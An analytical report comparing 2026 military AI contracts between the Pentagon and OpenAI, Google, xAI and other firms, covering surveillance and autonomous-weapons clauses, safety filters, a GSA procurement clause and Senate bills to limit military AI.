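OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists three "red lines". The company's technology was not to be used to carry out mass domestic surveillance, direct autonomous weapons or make high-stakes automated decisions, such as those in a "social credit" system. The first two closely resemble the limits that Anthropic had refused to drop, and OpenAI said its contract protected them better. In *Five Unresolved Issues in OpenAI’s Deal With the Department of Defense*, Laperruque (2026) asked why the Pentagon would accept from OpenAI what it had just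 rejected from Anthropic.

The published clauses of OpenAI's contract allow the Pentagon to use the model "for all lawful purposes", and most of the restrictions that follow depend on existing law or Pentagon policy. The contract wording is weaker than the red lines OpenAI used to summarize the deal.

#### The weapons clause

Under OpenAI's clause, the Pentagon may not use the model to "independently direct autonomous weapons" where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". That condition narrows the ban considerably, because Directive 3000.09 lets a weapon choose its own targets after senior officials have reviewed it. A drone that hunts for tanks by itself could therefore comply with OpenAI's clause but not with Anthropic's limit. The clause only stops the Pentagon from giving the model decisions that the Pentagon's own rules already reserve for a person.

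The contract also requires testing under the directive and cites the version dated 25 January 2023. Citing that date may be useful, because the White House ordered the Pentagon to update the directive in 2026. If a new version weakened the tests, OpenAI could argue that the old ones still applied to its models.

OpenAI relies more on controlling where its model runs. The Pentagon can reach the model only through the cloud, and OpenAI will not install it on "edge devices", such as a computer inside a drone. OpenAI argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need such a device. That is probably true of a drone that loses its radio link, but a model in a data centre could still choose targets for weapons that stay connected. OpenAI also gives up little with this restriction for now. *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) quotes a Google DeepMind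 researcher who said current language models were too large and slow to run inside a drone.

#### The first surveillance clauses

The original surveillance clauses added very little to existing law. They required intelligence work involving private information to comply with the Fourth Amendment, FISA, Executive Order 12333 and other rules that the Pentagon must already follow. Laperruque points out that the government has run several mass surveillance programmes under these authorities.

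The contract also prohibited "unconstrained monitoring" of US persons' private information. An agency that follows any written procedure could call its monitoring constrained, and it might not consider commercially available location data private. Another clause ruled out domestic law enforcement except where the Posse Comitatus Act "and other applicable law" permit it. That Act already generally keeps the military out of civilian policing, so the clause added no limit beyond existing law.

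OpenAI's staff made the terms sound stronger. Transformer's *OpenAI’s Pentagon red lines are a mirage* quotes Boaz Barak, who works on safety at the company, saying that the agreement did not permit analysis of bulk data on Americans from data brokers. Katrina Mulligan, its head of national security partnerships, claimed that the Pentagon had "no legal authority" for such work. Her claim is hard to reconcile with the purchases the Pentagon acknowledges. Barak may have described what OpenAI intended, but the clauses the company had published did not mention purchased data.

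#### The amendment of 2 March

After a backlash from staff and customers, Altman approached Emil Michael to change the contract, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). OpenAI published new wording on 2 March. OpenAI researcher Noam Brown, quoted by TechRadar, conceded that the original language had left "legitimate questions unanswered" about ways AI could enable legal surveillance.

Under the amendment, the model "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals". A second sentence states that the Pentagon understands this to prohibit "deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring" of them, including through the "procurement or use" of commercially acquired personal or identifiable information.

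On its face, the amendment is broader than Anthropic's limit in one way. It omits the word "mass", so it should stop the Pentagon from following even a single American through purchased data. It also explicitly mentions purchased data, the subject on which Anthropic's talks had broken down three days earlier. However, it protects only US persons and nationals, so it would normally leave out foreign students and visitors, whom a plain ban on "domestic" surveillance might have covered.

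The sentence opens with "Consistent with applicable laws". Tillipman (2026), in *Military AI Policy by Contract*, reads this phrase as tying the ban to legal authorities that the Pentagon interprets. On that reading, the amendment prohibits only surveillance that is already unlawful, and the agencies consider their data purchases lawful. The phrase could also just mean that the ban does not conflict with the law. The reference to purchased data favours this second reading, because there would be little point in mentioning purchases if the ban covered no lawful ones.

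The word "intentionally" is probably the biggest weakness, because the military could collect Americans' data and say it never meant to track them. This could happen if it bought a foreign app's location records to look for a suspect abroad and some of the app's users were American. Laperruque cites the Muslim prayer app whose data Special Operations Command bought. If only 1 per cent of its 98 million users were American, the military would have had location records on nearly a million Americans. The word should not excuse an agency that profiles the residents of an American city from their phones, because that profiling would be deliberate.

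Tillipman worries that compliance will depend on how officials describe a project rather than on what it produces. A rule for handling Americans' data that turns up by accident would have helped, such as a requirement that the Pentagon mask or delete it, but none of the published clauses contains one.

The word "surveillance" is also ambiguous. According to Laperruque, the government has long maintained that it covers collecting communications but not searching them afterwards. If so, the ban might not apply to an analyst who uses the model to find one American's emails in a foreign intelligence database. The published text does not define "tracking" or "monitoring" either. The amendment is clearer about purchased data because it covers "use" as well as "procurement", and including "use" would make no sense if only collection counted.

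The second sentence also begins "the Department understands", so it is the Pentagon's interpretation of the ban rather than a separate promise. It would still help OpenAI in a dispute, because the Pentagon would have to argue against what it wrote.

The new wording was still unsigned when Axios reported on it. In September, OpenAI's spokesman Nate Evans told The Intercept that the company's "signed agreement" contained all three red lines, but did not quote the final clauses.

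#### The intelligence agencies

OpenAI also announced that the Pentagon's intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would not use its services without a new agreement. This could be a bigger restriction than the amendment, because those agencies buy a lot of data and hold much of what the government intercepts. But OpenAI has said only that the Pentagon "affirmed" the restriction, and has not published a contract clause.

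Laperruque asks what happens when intelligence staff join a task force with other units, or when an intelligence agency asks another part of the Pentagon to run a search for it. In practice, intelligence agencies are not sharply separated from the rest of the military. Poulson found in *OpenAI contract with U.S. Cyber Command went unnoticed* that OpenAI had an active $3.5 million contract with Cyber Command, the military's cyberwarfare command, when it made the announcement. OpenAI board member Paul Nakasone once led both Cyber Command and the NSA. The contract does not contradict OpenAI's statement, because Cyber Command and the NSA are separate organisations, but they work closely together.

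#### If the law changes

OpenAI says its contract refers to the relevant laws and policies "as they exist today", so the Pentagon could not expand its permitted uses by loosening them later. OpenAI's national security lead said much the same about the phrase "all lawful use", according to Astral Codex Ten's *All Lawful Use*.

The published clauses only partly support this. They give an exact date for the weapons directive, but "FISA Act of 1978" is only the name of a statute that Congress has amended many times, and "applicable law" would normally mean the law on the day the Pentagon uses the model. Another clause may specify which version applies, but as Tillipman says, nobody can assess the freeze without the full agreement. If it works as OpenAI describes, it is a real concession by the Pentagon, because what a pure "any lawful use" clause permits changes whenever the law does.

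### OpenAI's technical safeguards

OpenAI says it retains "full discretion" over its safety stack, the filters and other controls around the model. It says it can run and update classifiers, which are programs that detect forbidden requests, and that it has staff with security clearances working alongside the government's users. If this is accurate, OpenAI can check whether its limits are followed far better than Anthropic, which could not see the military's prompts.

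It would also give OpenAI some of the power that Michael feared from Anthropic, because a filter could block a lawful request in the middle of an operation. Tillipman asks whether the filter or the permission for all lawful purposes would prevail in that case. Hegseth's January memo told officials to prefer models without such constraints. Altman evidently expected the safeguards to last only as long as the Pentagon tolerated them. He told employees that they "do not get to make operational decisions", and hoped that good models would keep the government interested "even if our safety stack annoys them".

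The amended contract dated 27 February has a section called "System Oversight", which the government redacted in full. An unredacted part provides for OpenAI engineers to help military users, including at combatant commands, the headquarters that run operations. These engineers may not be the best people to report a commander's misuse of the system, because their job is to make it work for that commander.

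The Pentagon also tried to reduce the model's refusals. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) reports that a contract document released by the government contained a clause asking for "minimal refusal rates." OpenAI says the document was a draft that it rejected. A government lawyer confirmed that the document was the signed version, then withdrew the confirmation within hours. Even if OpenAI is right, the draft shows that the Pentagon wanted fewer limits in the model as well as in the contract.

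Filters can also fail even if no one asks to remove them. *A Guide to the Pentagon’s Dance With Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026) notes that current guardrails do not always work as designed and that an agency could use AI for surveillance in ways the guardrails would not detect.

### Google's agreement

Google signed its classified deal on 27 April, according to a source in Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026). The company confirmed that it had amended its Pentagon contract and would provide access to its models through an API, which lets other software use them. It has not published the terms. The reported wording comes from The Information, which relied on a single anonymous source, according to The Next Web's *Google signs classified AI deal with the Pentagon*.

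Google's reported contract with the Pentagon allows use for "any lawful government purpose". It adds that the system is not intended, and "should not be used", for mass surveillance at home or autonomous weapons without "appropriate human oversight and control". Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI, quoted in Transformer's *Google’s Pentagon deal blindsided its own AI researchers*, says that "should not" imposes no enforceable obligation, unlike "shall not". OpenAI's amendment uses "shall not".

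It is also unclear whether the sentence's words about human oversight apply only to weapons or to surveillance as well. If they apply to both, the Pentagon could conduct mass surveillance of Americans as long as a person supervised it. Google's public statement, quoted in Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026), has the same ambiguity.

Google's wording lists "target selection" among the uses that need appropriate human oversight, so it covers software that recommends targets. Anthropic's weapons limit did not restrict such software when a human made the final decision. Google's wording might have gone further than Anthropic's limit if it had used "shall not" and set a minimum time for human review.

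Other terms weaken the sentence further. Google reportedly has no right to "control or veto lawful Government operational decision-making", and it agreed to adjust its safety settings at the government's request. Bullock reads this as an obligation to remove any safeguard that blocks a lawful purpose. OpenAI says it has kept the right to decide whether to remove its own safeguards.

On the day Google confirmed the deal, Bloomberg reported that the company had dropped out of a $100 million contest to develop drone swarms, according to The Next Web. A developer can therefore still decline to build a particular weapon, even if it has given up its say over how the Pentagon uses its general-purpose model.

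### xAI and the agreements of May 2026

Nobody has published xAI's terms for classified work. A defence official confirmed that the company accepted the Pentagon's standard, and no report describes any limits it kept. Altman predicted that another developer, probably xAI, would tell the Pentagon "We'll do whatever you want", but his company competes with xAI.

On 1 May the Pentagon announced agreements to put AI from eight companies on its classified networks. Breaking Defense (2026) lists them as Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, Oracle, Reflection and SpaceX, Musk's rocket company. xAI is not listed separately, presumably because the SpaceX agreement covers Grok.

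According to DW, the Pentagon described the purpose as "lawful operational use", and Oracle (2026) announced that its agreement was "for lawful use". These phrases are consistent with an "any lawful use" clause, but a press release might not mention exceptions. Nolan reports that Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon accepted terms similar to those of OpenAI and xAI.

A limit would not have the same effect for each company because they provide different things. Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle run cloud services that can host other developers' models. Reflection makes open-source AI, which customers can usually run and modify themselves, so it would have little technical control over how the Pentagon used a model even if its contract strictly limited that use.

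### The terms side by side

The table compares what is known of each developer's position. Anthropic's row describes the terms that the Pentagon rejected.

| Developer | Surveillance limit | Weapons limit | Who interprets it | If the law changes | Is the text public? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | No mass domestic surveillance | No fully autonomous weapons | Disputed between Anthropic and the Pentagon | The limits stay the same | No, only Anthropic's description |
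| OpenAI | No intentional domestic surveillance of US persons, including through purchased data | No independent direction of autonomous weapons where law or policy requires human control | Mainly the Pentagon, though OpenAI runs the filters | OpenAI says the rules at signing still apply | Some clauses |
| Google | "Should not" be used for domestic mass surveillance | "Should not" be used for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight | The Pentagon | Permission probably changes with the law | No, only wording in press reports |
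| xAI | None known | None known | Presumably the Pentagon | Permission probably changes with the law | No |
| Amazon, Microsoft, Nvidia, Oracle, Reflection, SpaceX | None known | None known | Presumably the Pentagon | Permission probably changes with the law | No, only brief announcements |

### Public usage policies

The developers' public rules on surveillance also differ. Anthropic's policy generally requires the consent of the person being tracked, whereas OpenAI's rule against "unauthorized monitoring of individuals", as Gizmodo quoted it in 2025, does not specify who must authorise the monitoring. Legal authority to monitor someone might therefore be enough under OpenAI's rule but not under Anthropic's.

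Until 2024, OpenAI's public rules explicitly banned "military and warfare" uses, according to The Intercept. OpenAI removed that general ban before it agreed to sell to the Pentagon, whereas Anthropic keeps its public ban on weapons work and makes exceptions by contract.

AI developers' public policies matter most for customers that have not negotiated their own terms, including many civilian agencies. These policies may come to matter less for those agencies too. Tillipman reports that the General Services Administration has proposed a clause for civilian purchases that would stop AI systems from refusing requests because of a supplier's "discretionary policies".

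### Project Maven and Google's abandoned pledges

In 2018, Google decided not to renew its contract for Project Maven, a Pentagon project that used AI to analyse drone footage, because its employees objected. Thousands signed a petition and several resigned. The company then published AI principles pledging not to develop AI for weapons or for surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms.

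Google's refusal kept its own technology out of Maven for years, but Palantir and other contractors took over the work for the Pentagon. Claude later became part of Maven's targeting system.

In February 2025, Google removed the pledge on weapons and surveillance from its public principles. Employees had less influence by then. A former employee who had resigned over Maven told Nolan that Google had since closed many internal mailing lists and an internal social network, and that layoffs across the industry had weakened workers' bargaining position. In 2024, Google fired more than two dozen employees who protested Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract with Israel.

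### What staff and customers changed in 2026

Criticism led OpenAI to amend its deal within days. Hundreds of OpenAI and Google employees signed an open letter supporting Anthropic's position, at least one senior OpenAI employee resigned, and some customers cancelled their ChatGPT accounts. The Decoder reported that enough of them switched to Claude to make it number one in Apple's App Store. Altman admitted that the deal had "looked opportunistic and sloppy" and negotiated the surveillance amendment. Nobody appears to have won a similar change to the weapons clause.

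Google's employees had no such success. More than 100 of them had urged Jeff Dean, one of the company's chief scientists, to refuse any deal that crossed the two red lines. On 27 April more than 600 employees, including over 20 directors and vice presidents, signed a letter asking the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to reject classified work, according to AFP's *600 Google staff urge CEO to reject classified military AI contract* (2026). Google signed the deal the same day, and staff learned of it from the news.

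A DeepMind researcher told Nolan that the number of signatures later grew to about a thousand. In May, DeepMind workers in Britain began trying to form a union, according to *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts* (Nolan, 2026). There is no sign that any of this changed the contract.

OpenAI was easier to pressure than Google. It had published clauses that lawyers could criticise in detail, and ChatGPT's users could switch in a few minutes to Claude, whose developer, Anthropic, was in the news for refusing similar terms. Google published no clauses, and according to the DeepMind researcher, some of its employees had not heard of the letter. Few people would give up Google's search engine and email over the wording of a defence contract.

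### A new supplier or better wording?

On weapons, the Pentagon largely got rid of Anthropic's limits by buying from other companies. No rival is known to have kept a ban on fully autonomous weapons that goes beyond the Pentagon's own policy. The department took about seven months to remove Claude, but it now has several suppliers. On 31 August it added Grok and ChatGPT to its general AI portal, which already offered Google's Gemini, according to *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026).

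Each agreement also made the next one easier to defend. When Google confirmed its deal, it said it was proud to belong to a "broad consortium" of companies supporting national security, according to the Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects* (2026). A company that refuses alone has to explain to investors why it is turning down business that all its competitors accept.

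The other reading is that Anthropic lost its contract but won better terms for the public elsewhere. The evidence is OpenAI's surveillance amendment. Michael accepted its explicit reference to purchased data only days after he reportedly insisted that Anthropic allow the Pentagon to process such data. Without the dispute, far fewer people would have studied OpenAI's clauses, and the customers who left OpenAI would have had less reason to choose Claude.

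He may have agreed because the word "intentionally" left the Pentagon enough latitude, or because the contract did not cover the intelligence agencies anyway. Anthropic's exclusion may also have given OpenAI more bargaining power. The Pentagon had just lost one leading developer, and Axios reported that the OpenAI deal seemed to be "on thin ice" unless the two sides addressed the surveillance concerns.

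OpenAI had asked the Pentagon to offer the same terms to every AI developer, but eight weeks later Google signed a contract that reportedly lacks even OpenAI's guarantee on surveillance. The Pentagon needed Google less than it had needed OpenAI, and Google's managers seem to have worried less about a backlash.

OpenAI's amendment also binds the Pentagon only when it uses OpenAI's models. An official who thinks a project might count as intentional surveillance of Americans could most easily avoid the restriction by running the project on Gemini or Grok. The amendment would prevent the project only if those models could not do the work, and sorting location records does not require the best model.

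## Who should set the limits: companies, the executive or Congress

A statute could cover every developer's models, which no single contract can. Amodei wants Congress to act, and the Pentagon says it will obey the law. In principle, then, both accept that Congress may set the limits, but they disagree about who should set them until it does.

### The case for leaving it to the government

Hegseth's objection to a supplier's "veto" is an argument about accountability. Voters choose the president, the Senate confirms the defense secretary, and Congress can question him, cut his budget or impeach him. Nobody outside Anthropic can remove Amodei in this way. If his company sets a bad limit and soldiers die as a result, the public will blame the government that bought the model.

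Scott Alexander replies in Astral Codex Ten that Anthropic never stopped the Pentagon from deciding anything, because the department was free to buy from someone else. He suggests OpenAI or Google, or Grok if both refused. On this view, when a company refuses, elected officials lose access to one product but keep all their powers. This argument was less convincing at the start of 2026, when Claude was the only model in the Pentagon's classified systems, than after May, when eight companies had agreements. Accountability also depends on voters and legislators finding out what officials do, which is difficult when the work is secret.

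The essay in Tech Policy Press argued that a company's principles can change with its owners or its finances. A developer that refuses to profile Americans might later refuse to help defend an ally. If the few companies with the best models all refused the same thing, they would be making national policy without being elected. Competition has prevented this so far, since OpenAI and others took the work.

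The government's most practical argument is that a commander cannot base plans on a private company's interpretation of a contract term. Michael made this kind of argument when he complained about having to call Anthropic for an exception. Suppose a drone loses its radio link and can still search for its target. If a statute governs the case, a military lawyer can advise the commander, who can then act. The supplier may disagree with the lawyer if the limit is in a contract instead.

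Alexander accepts that the Pentagon may reasonably refuse limits on its actions, but says it should then not sign contracts that impose them. That is a fair answer about who broke faith, since the department had accepted the terms in 2025, but it does not help the commander. A contract would help more if it defined its terms in advance, left disputes until after the operation and gave the supplier no right to interrupt. Anthropic's arrangement was already close to this, because the company could not block a prompt on a classified network, but it lacked the definitions.

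### The case for letting suppliers refuse

The simplest defence of Anthropic is that any seller may decline a sale. Alexander argues that citizens have a duty to obey their country's laws, which include freedom of contract and conscience, but no further duty to take part in what they believe is an attack on other people's freedoms. If a valid law compels a company to help, he thinks the company should obey or accept the punishment for disobedience.

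The best reply is that a defence supplier differs from an ordinary seller. Congress passed the Defense Production Act because the military sometimes needs a particular factory's output more than the factory's other customers do. Once soldiers depend on a model, its developer cannot simply stop supplying it. But this justifies requiring notice and help with a handover, which Amodei offered, rather than requiring a sale without conditions.

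Alexander would also have preferred the Defense Production Act to the supply chain designation. To use the Act, the government would have had to force unwilling scientists to work on surveillance and accept the bad publicity, which he calls "the system functioning as intended". A refusal may therefore be useful even if it fails, because officials have to overcome it openly. Something like this happened less than two weeks after the exclusion, when Axios' *Dems drafting AI guardrails for autonomous weapons, domestic spying* (2026) reported that Senate Democrats were writing bills on the two uses Anthropic had refused.

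Supporters of supplier limits also say the executive should not judge its own restraint. ARI's *NDAA Letter to SASC and HASC AI and Autonomous Weapons* (2026), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, points out that Directive 3000.09 never defines "appropriate levels of human judgment" and that the Pentagon can rewrite it without a vote in Congress. ARI uses this to argue for a statute, but the same points also explain why a supplier might want a contract term, which the Pentagon cannot change alone.

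According to Newswav, the Pentagon says it already behaves as its critics want. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans or in weapons that "operate without human involvement". The value of such a promise depends on the official who makes it. A stronger reply to the critics is that Anthropic also judges its own conduct. The company decides privately which exceptions to grant, and it earns money when it interprets its rules loosely. When Amodei said that the military's use of Claude before the Minab strike complied with Anthropic's policies, he did not know what part Claude had played.

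Amodei and Alexander both think a supplier's limit matters most where the law fails, but Amodei worries that the law lags behind the technology, while Alexander worries that officials will ignore it. A contract can deal with the first problem fairly well, because an agency that looks for gaps in the law may still respect an agreement it has signed. It would help less with the second, because officials who ignore the law are unlikely to respect a contract either, and on a classified network Anthropic would probably never find out about a breach.

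### Critics of both sides

Some critics want neither the Pentagon nor a company to decide. Rosen objects that OpenAI and the Pentagon negotiated their safeguards hastily, privately and without congressional oversight. Senator Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat, told defence officials at a hearing that they had "really no law" to guide them on AI, and that this was Congress's fault rather than theirs.

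Others think Anthropic's two limits miss much of the harm. Rosen notes that neither Anthropic's terms nor OpenAI's prohibit mass surveillance of foreigners, which has concerned American allies since Edward Snowden's disclosures. She also worries about software that proposes targets or otherwise supports decisions. Militaries have used it in Gaza, Ukraine and Iran, and neither limit covers it as long as a human makes the final decision.

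Keeping a human in charge may not be enough. Just Security warns of automation bias, the tendency to defer to a machine even when other evidence contradicts it. Operators who rely on AI can also lose the skill to judge for themselves. Both risks are good reasons to regulate how officers review a target, as well as whether they do. But a supplier that banned all AI targeting support would have had to keep Claude out of the Maven system, and the Pentagon would have been even less likely to accept that.

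### The GSA's clause for civilian agencies

The executive branch can set the terms for all its suppliers through procurement rules. On 6 March 2026, a week after removing Anthropic from its catalogue, the General Services Administration published a draft clause for AI contracts, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). The clause would have given the government an irrevocable licence to use an AI system "for any lawful Government purpose" during the contract. It would also have prohibited the system from refusing requests on the basis of the supplier's "discretionary policies", and would have overridden any conflicting commercial terms.

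The clause would have extended much of Hegseth's January policy to civilian agencies. An FBI contractor that bought Claude under it could have used the model to follow a US resident's posts for any lawful purpose, whatever Anthropic's public usage policy said about consent. A company that resold a model would also have been responsible for the developer's compliance.

The draft did not, however, require suppliers to retrain a model or alter its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Suppliers would have had to remove a filter that enforced the usage policy, but they could apparently have kept refusals that came from training. An agency and a supplier could also have agreed to revise the licence for a particular order, so an agency could still have accepted a surveillance limit.

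Contractors objected to the unlimited licence, the ban on foreign AI components and the GSA's informal way of making the rule. The GSA published a new version on 17 June. *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026) reports that it drops both the lawful-purpose licence and the ban on refusals. Under this version, the government may use a model only for the purposes and work defined in the contract or order, and only through the features the supplier sells commercially.

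The revised clause does not protect a supplier's limits. An agency could still write "any lawful purpose" into the scope of an order and refuse to buy from anyone who objected. The new version is also stricter in some ways. It applies to all GSA-administered contracts under which a language model processes government data, with exceptions for ordinary products such as word processors. It drops the provision that let the two sides revise the terms of an order by agreement, so any change needs the contracting officer's written authorisation. Suppliers must "ensure" that their models are truthful and free of ideological manipulation, whereas the March draft required only commercial efforts.

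Comments on the revision closed on 3 August. That day the Professional Services Council, which represents government contractors, welcomed the narrower licence but called some duties unworkable for developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download (PSC 2026). According to the law firm Parker Poe (2026), the GSA may adopt the clause through formal rulemaking, a "deviation" from its existing rules, or both. Pullin and colleagues expected the agency to add the clause to existing catalogue contracts in a mass update.

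A procurement clause is a poor way to restrain an executive that resists limits, because the executive writes it. The GSA could restore the March wording in a later revision. Contracting officers would enforce the clause against suppliers, who could dispute their decisions before a contract appeals board or a court. Someone an agency had profiled could not enforce the clause, because they would not be a party to the contract.

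### Bills in the Senate

Several Democratic senators have proposed putting versions of the two limits into law. The first proposal, Sen. Elissa Slotkin's AI Guardrails Act, would stop the Pentagon from using AI to launch nuclear weapons, spy on people in the United States or kill with autonomous weapons outside human control. Her office's *AI Guardrails Act 1 Pager* (2026) argues that some decisions are too consequential for machines "regardless of the merits" of letting AI make them. Amodei's position on weapons is less firm because it depends on how reliable the models are.

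The text of the bill is less strict than the summary. Responsible Statecraft, a magazine that favours military restraint, reports that the bill bans autonomous killing "without appropriate levels of human judgment and supervision", which is close to the directive's wording. It also bans spying on "individuals or groups in the United States" without a legal reason, but an agency that considers its data purchases lawful would say that it had one.

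Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, followed with the Human Authority in Lethal Operations (HALO) Act. According to Gizmodo, it would give a human commander the final say on any action by an autonomous weapon system. It would also require detailed records of how the military chose its targets and protect whistleblowers. Anthropic's limits were so hard to enforce because outsiders cannot see a breach, and the records and whistleblower protections would help with that problem.

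Sen. Kirsten Gillibrand of New York went further on weapons. Her office's *Gillibrand Introduces Groundbreaking New Bill* (2026) says her bill would prohibit the development of "offensive" fully autonomous weapons, which suggests that systems for shooting down missiles could continue. It would also ban AI from choosing targets for nuclear weapons or launching them. González, a critic quoted in Responsible Statecraft, says it is misleading to suggest that the bill will "prohibit" the military's use of AI. According to Defense One's *New bill aims to regulate military uses of AI* (2026), no other senator had joined the bill when she announced it, and she planned to offer parts of it as amendments to the annual defence bill.

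| Bill and sponsor | Domestic surveillance | Autonomous weapons | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Guardrails Act (Slotkin) | No AI spying on people in the US without a legal reason | No lethal use without appropriate human judgment and supervision | Introduced 17 March and sent to the Armed Services Committee |
| HALO Act (Schiff) | Bans AI in some cases of mass surveillance | A human commander has the final say | Introduced by early June |
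| Secure and Accountable Military AI Act (Gillibrand) | No mass domestic surveillance | No development of offensive fully autonomous weapons | Introduced 2 June without co-sponsors |
| Coons–Reed bill | Less specific than the other three | Human judgment, supervision and a way to intervene | Introduced 8 June and largely included in the Senate's draft defence bill |

The bill tracker wtfvote.us's page *AI Guardrails Act of 2026* (2026) lists no vote on Slotkin's bill. Any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse. In practice, these proposals depend on the defence bill.

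### The defence authorization act for 2027

The National Defense Authorization Act sets defence policy each year. It is one of the few bills that Congress treats as essential, so a provision that would fail on its own can become law as part of it. The Senate Armed Services Committee approved its draft for fiscal 2027 on 10 June by 18 votes to 9.

Its AI provisions come mostly from a bill by Chris Coons and Jack Reed, two senior Democrats on defence, and the committee's Republican majority accepted them into the base text. Slotkin had told NOTUS, in *Lawmakers Move to Draw Red Lines Around the Pentagon’s Use of AI*, that inclusion in the base text meant the parties agreed, saying "It wouldn't have made it in there if it were a controversial thing."

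#### What the Senate draft would require

The draft would put "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law and specify in more detail what the phrase requires. Liang reports that humans would have to be able to supervise a weapon, intervene and take manual control. The military would have to keep records of how the weapon selected its targets. The Pentagon would keep a register of failures and near misses, and AI would not be allowed to decide to launch a nuclear weapon.

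Like the directive, but unlike Anthropic's limit, the draft would still allow a fully autonomous weapon to choose its own targets. But its requirement for a way to intervene could prove strict. Nobody can call back a drone that keeps searching for targets after an enemy has jammed its radio link, so the Pentagon would have to explain how such a drone complied. A device that made the drone stop searching when it lost contact might be enough, but it would also remove much of the military reason for letting the drone act alone.

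The surveillance provision is harder to assess. According to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026), the draft would ban the use of AI to monitor, track, profile or target individuals in the United States. Taken literally, that is much wider than Anthropic's limit, because it would protect noncitizens as well as citizens, and a single person as well as a whole city. It would also stop the Pentagon from using AI to compare visitors' faces with pictures of known terrorists. The ban presumably has exceptions, and Liang finds the draft less specific on surveillance than the other Democratic proposals. If the exceptions cover anything with a legal basis, the draft would add few restrictions on the use of purchased data.

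The draft also includes much of a bill by Senator Mark Kelly and Representative Suhas Subramanyam. According to Small Wars Journal (2026), Kelly's provision would put Directive 3000.09 into law and effectively override any attempt to remove humans from lethal decisions under President Trump's order to rewrite the directive. Kelly still voted against the draft as a whole, citing its $1.15 trillion cost.

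#### The House version

The House committee's version would leave more to the Pentagon. It gives the department a year to update its policy on autonomous weapons and requires procedures to identify the commanders who authorise, supervise and end an attack. In *The NDAA*, Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) note that the Senate draft is far more detailed but does not say what happens to the directive's waiver for urgent military need. They suggest that Congress could put all or part of the directive into law, keep some power to waive it, and let a strict version expire after one or two years. An expiry date would address the concern that a statute becomes obsolete as models improve, but it would also let an executive that opposes the limits wait for them to lapse.

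#### Whether it will pass

Neither set of provisions is law yet. The House passed its bill on 22 July by 216 votes to 212, with an unrelated bill on voter eligibility attached, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA* (2026). On 14 July, the Senate had voted 50 to 46 to open debate on its own version, short of the 60 votes needed. LegiScan's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) records another motion to take up the bill on 27 July. In mid-October, Cooper and Burke's *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (2026) still compared the bill the House passed with the Senate committee's version.

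The delay is not unusual. Since the 1970s, these acts have become law an average of 45 days into the fiscal year, or in mid-November. On 22 October the Center for American Progress was still urging legislators to include strong limits, in *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*. In November the bill was still open enough to changes that supporters of Section 702 hoped to attach its renewal. The two chambers must agree on one text, and negotiators could easily choose the House's weaker wording.

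#### Who could enforce it

A statute would bind the Pentagon in a way that no directive or contract can, because Hegseth could not rewrite it. Trump could veto the bill, but Congress could override him, as it did with the defence act for fiscal 2021. A statute would also narrow the "any lawful use" clause. If Congress prohibited an activity, the clause would no longer permit it on Claude, Grok or any other model, and a developer that refused to help would be declining an unlawful request.

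Enforcement would be harder, because courts hear cases only from people who can show that the government has harmed them, and people under secret surveillance usually cannot. In 2013 the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to Section 702 because the plaintiffs could not show that the government had intercepted their messages. Someone wrongly targeted abroad by an autonomous weapon would have even less chance in an American court.

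Congress would therefore have to do most of the enforcing itself. It can hold hearings, demand records and refuse to fund a programme. Officials who spend money that Congress has withheld can face criminal penalties, although the Justice Department, part of the executive, decides whether to prosecute. Congress also needs to know what to ask about. The defence act for fiscal 2026 requires the Pentagon to tell Congress within 30 days of waiving the review of an autonomous weapon, and to explain why in an unclassified notice. The Senate draft's target records and failure register would give Congress more information. A hostile Pentagon could withhold or classify some of it, but would then be breaking a law rather than changing its own policy.

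### Restricting data purchases

Congress could also stop agencies from buying the data, whatever tools they use to analyse it. The best-known proposal is the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act, which Representative Warren Davidson, a Republican, sponsored. Senators Ron Wyden, a Democrat, and Rand Paul, a Republican, introduced a Senate version. The bill would have barred police and intelligence agencies from buying records about people's phones and online accounts that they would otherwise need a court order to obtain. The House passed it in April 2024 by 219 votes to 199, but it lapsed in January 2025 without a Senate vote.

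A ban on purchases would directly address the bulk data over which Anthropic's talks broke down. It would apply regardless of whether surveillance counted as "mass" or which developer's model an agency used. But the ban would need to define carefully which agencies it covers. Special Operations Command, which bought location data from the Muslim prayer app, is not a police force or formally part of the intelligence community, so the 2024 bill might not have applied to it. A ban also would not affect Americans' messages that agencies collect while watching foreigners.

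A ban with a warrant procedure would still let an agency trace a foreign spy's contacts if it could persuade a judge. It would hinder work in which analysts don't yet know whom they are looking for, and the agencies would probably fight hardest to keep that work.

This kind of rule would be easier to enforce than a limit on analysis. An agency can run a model on a database without anyone outside knowing, but to buy data it needs a contract, a payment and a private company willing to sell. Auditors can find the payment, and Congress could make the broker liable as well as the agency. The 2024 bill would also have kept unlawfully bought records out of court, giving defendants a reason to challenge them. That would not have helped people whom an agency watches but never charges.

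The lapse of Section 702 gives supporters of a purchase ban an opportunity. Intelligence officials want the programme back, and its backers need votes. Legislators who care about purchased data could demand limits on that data in exchange for their support.
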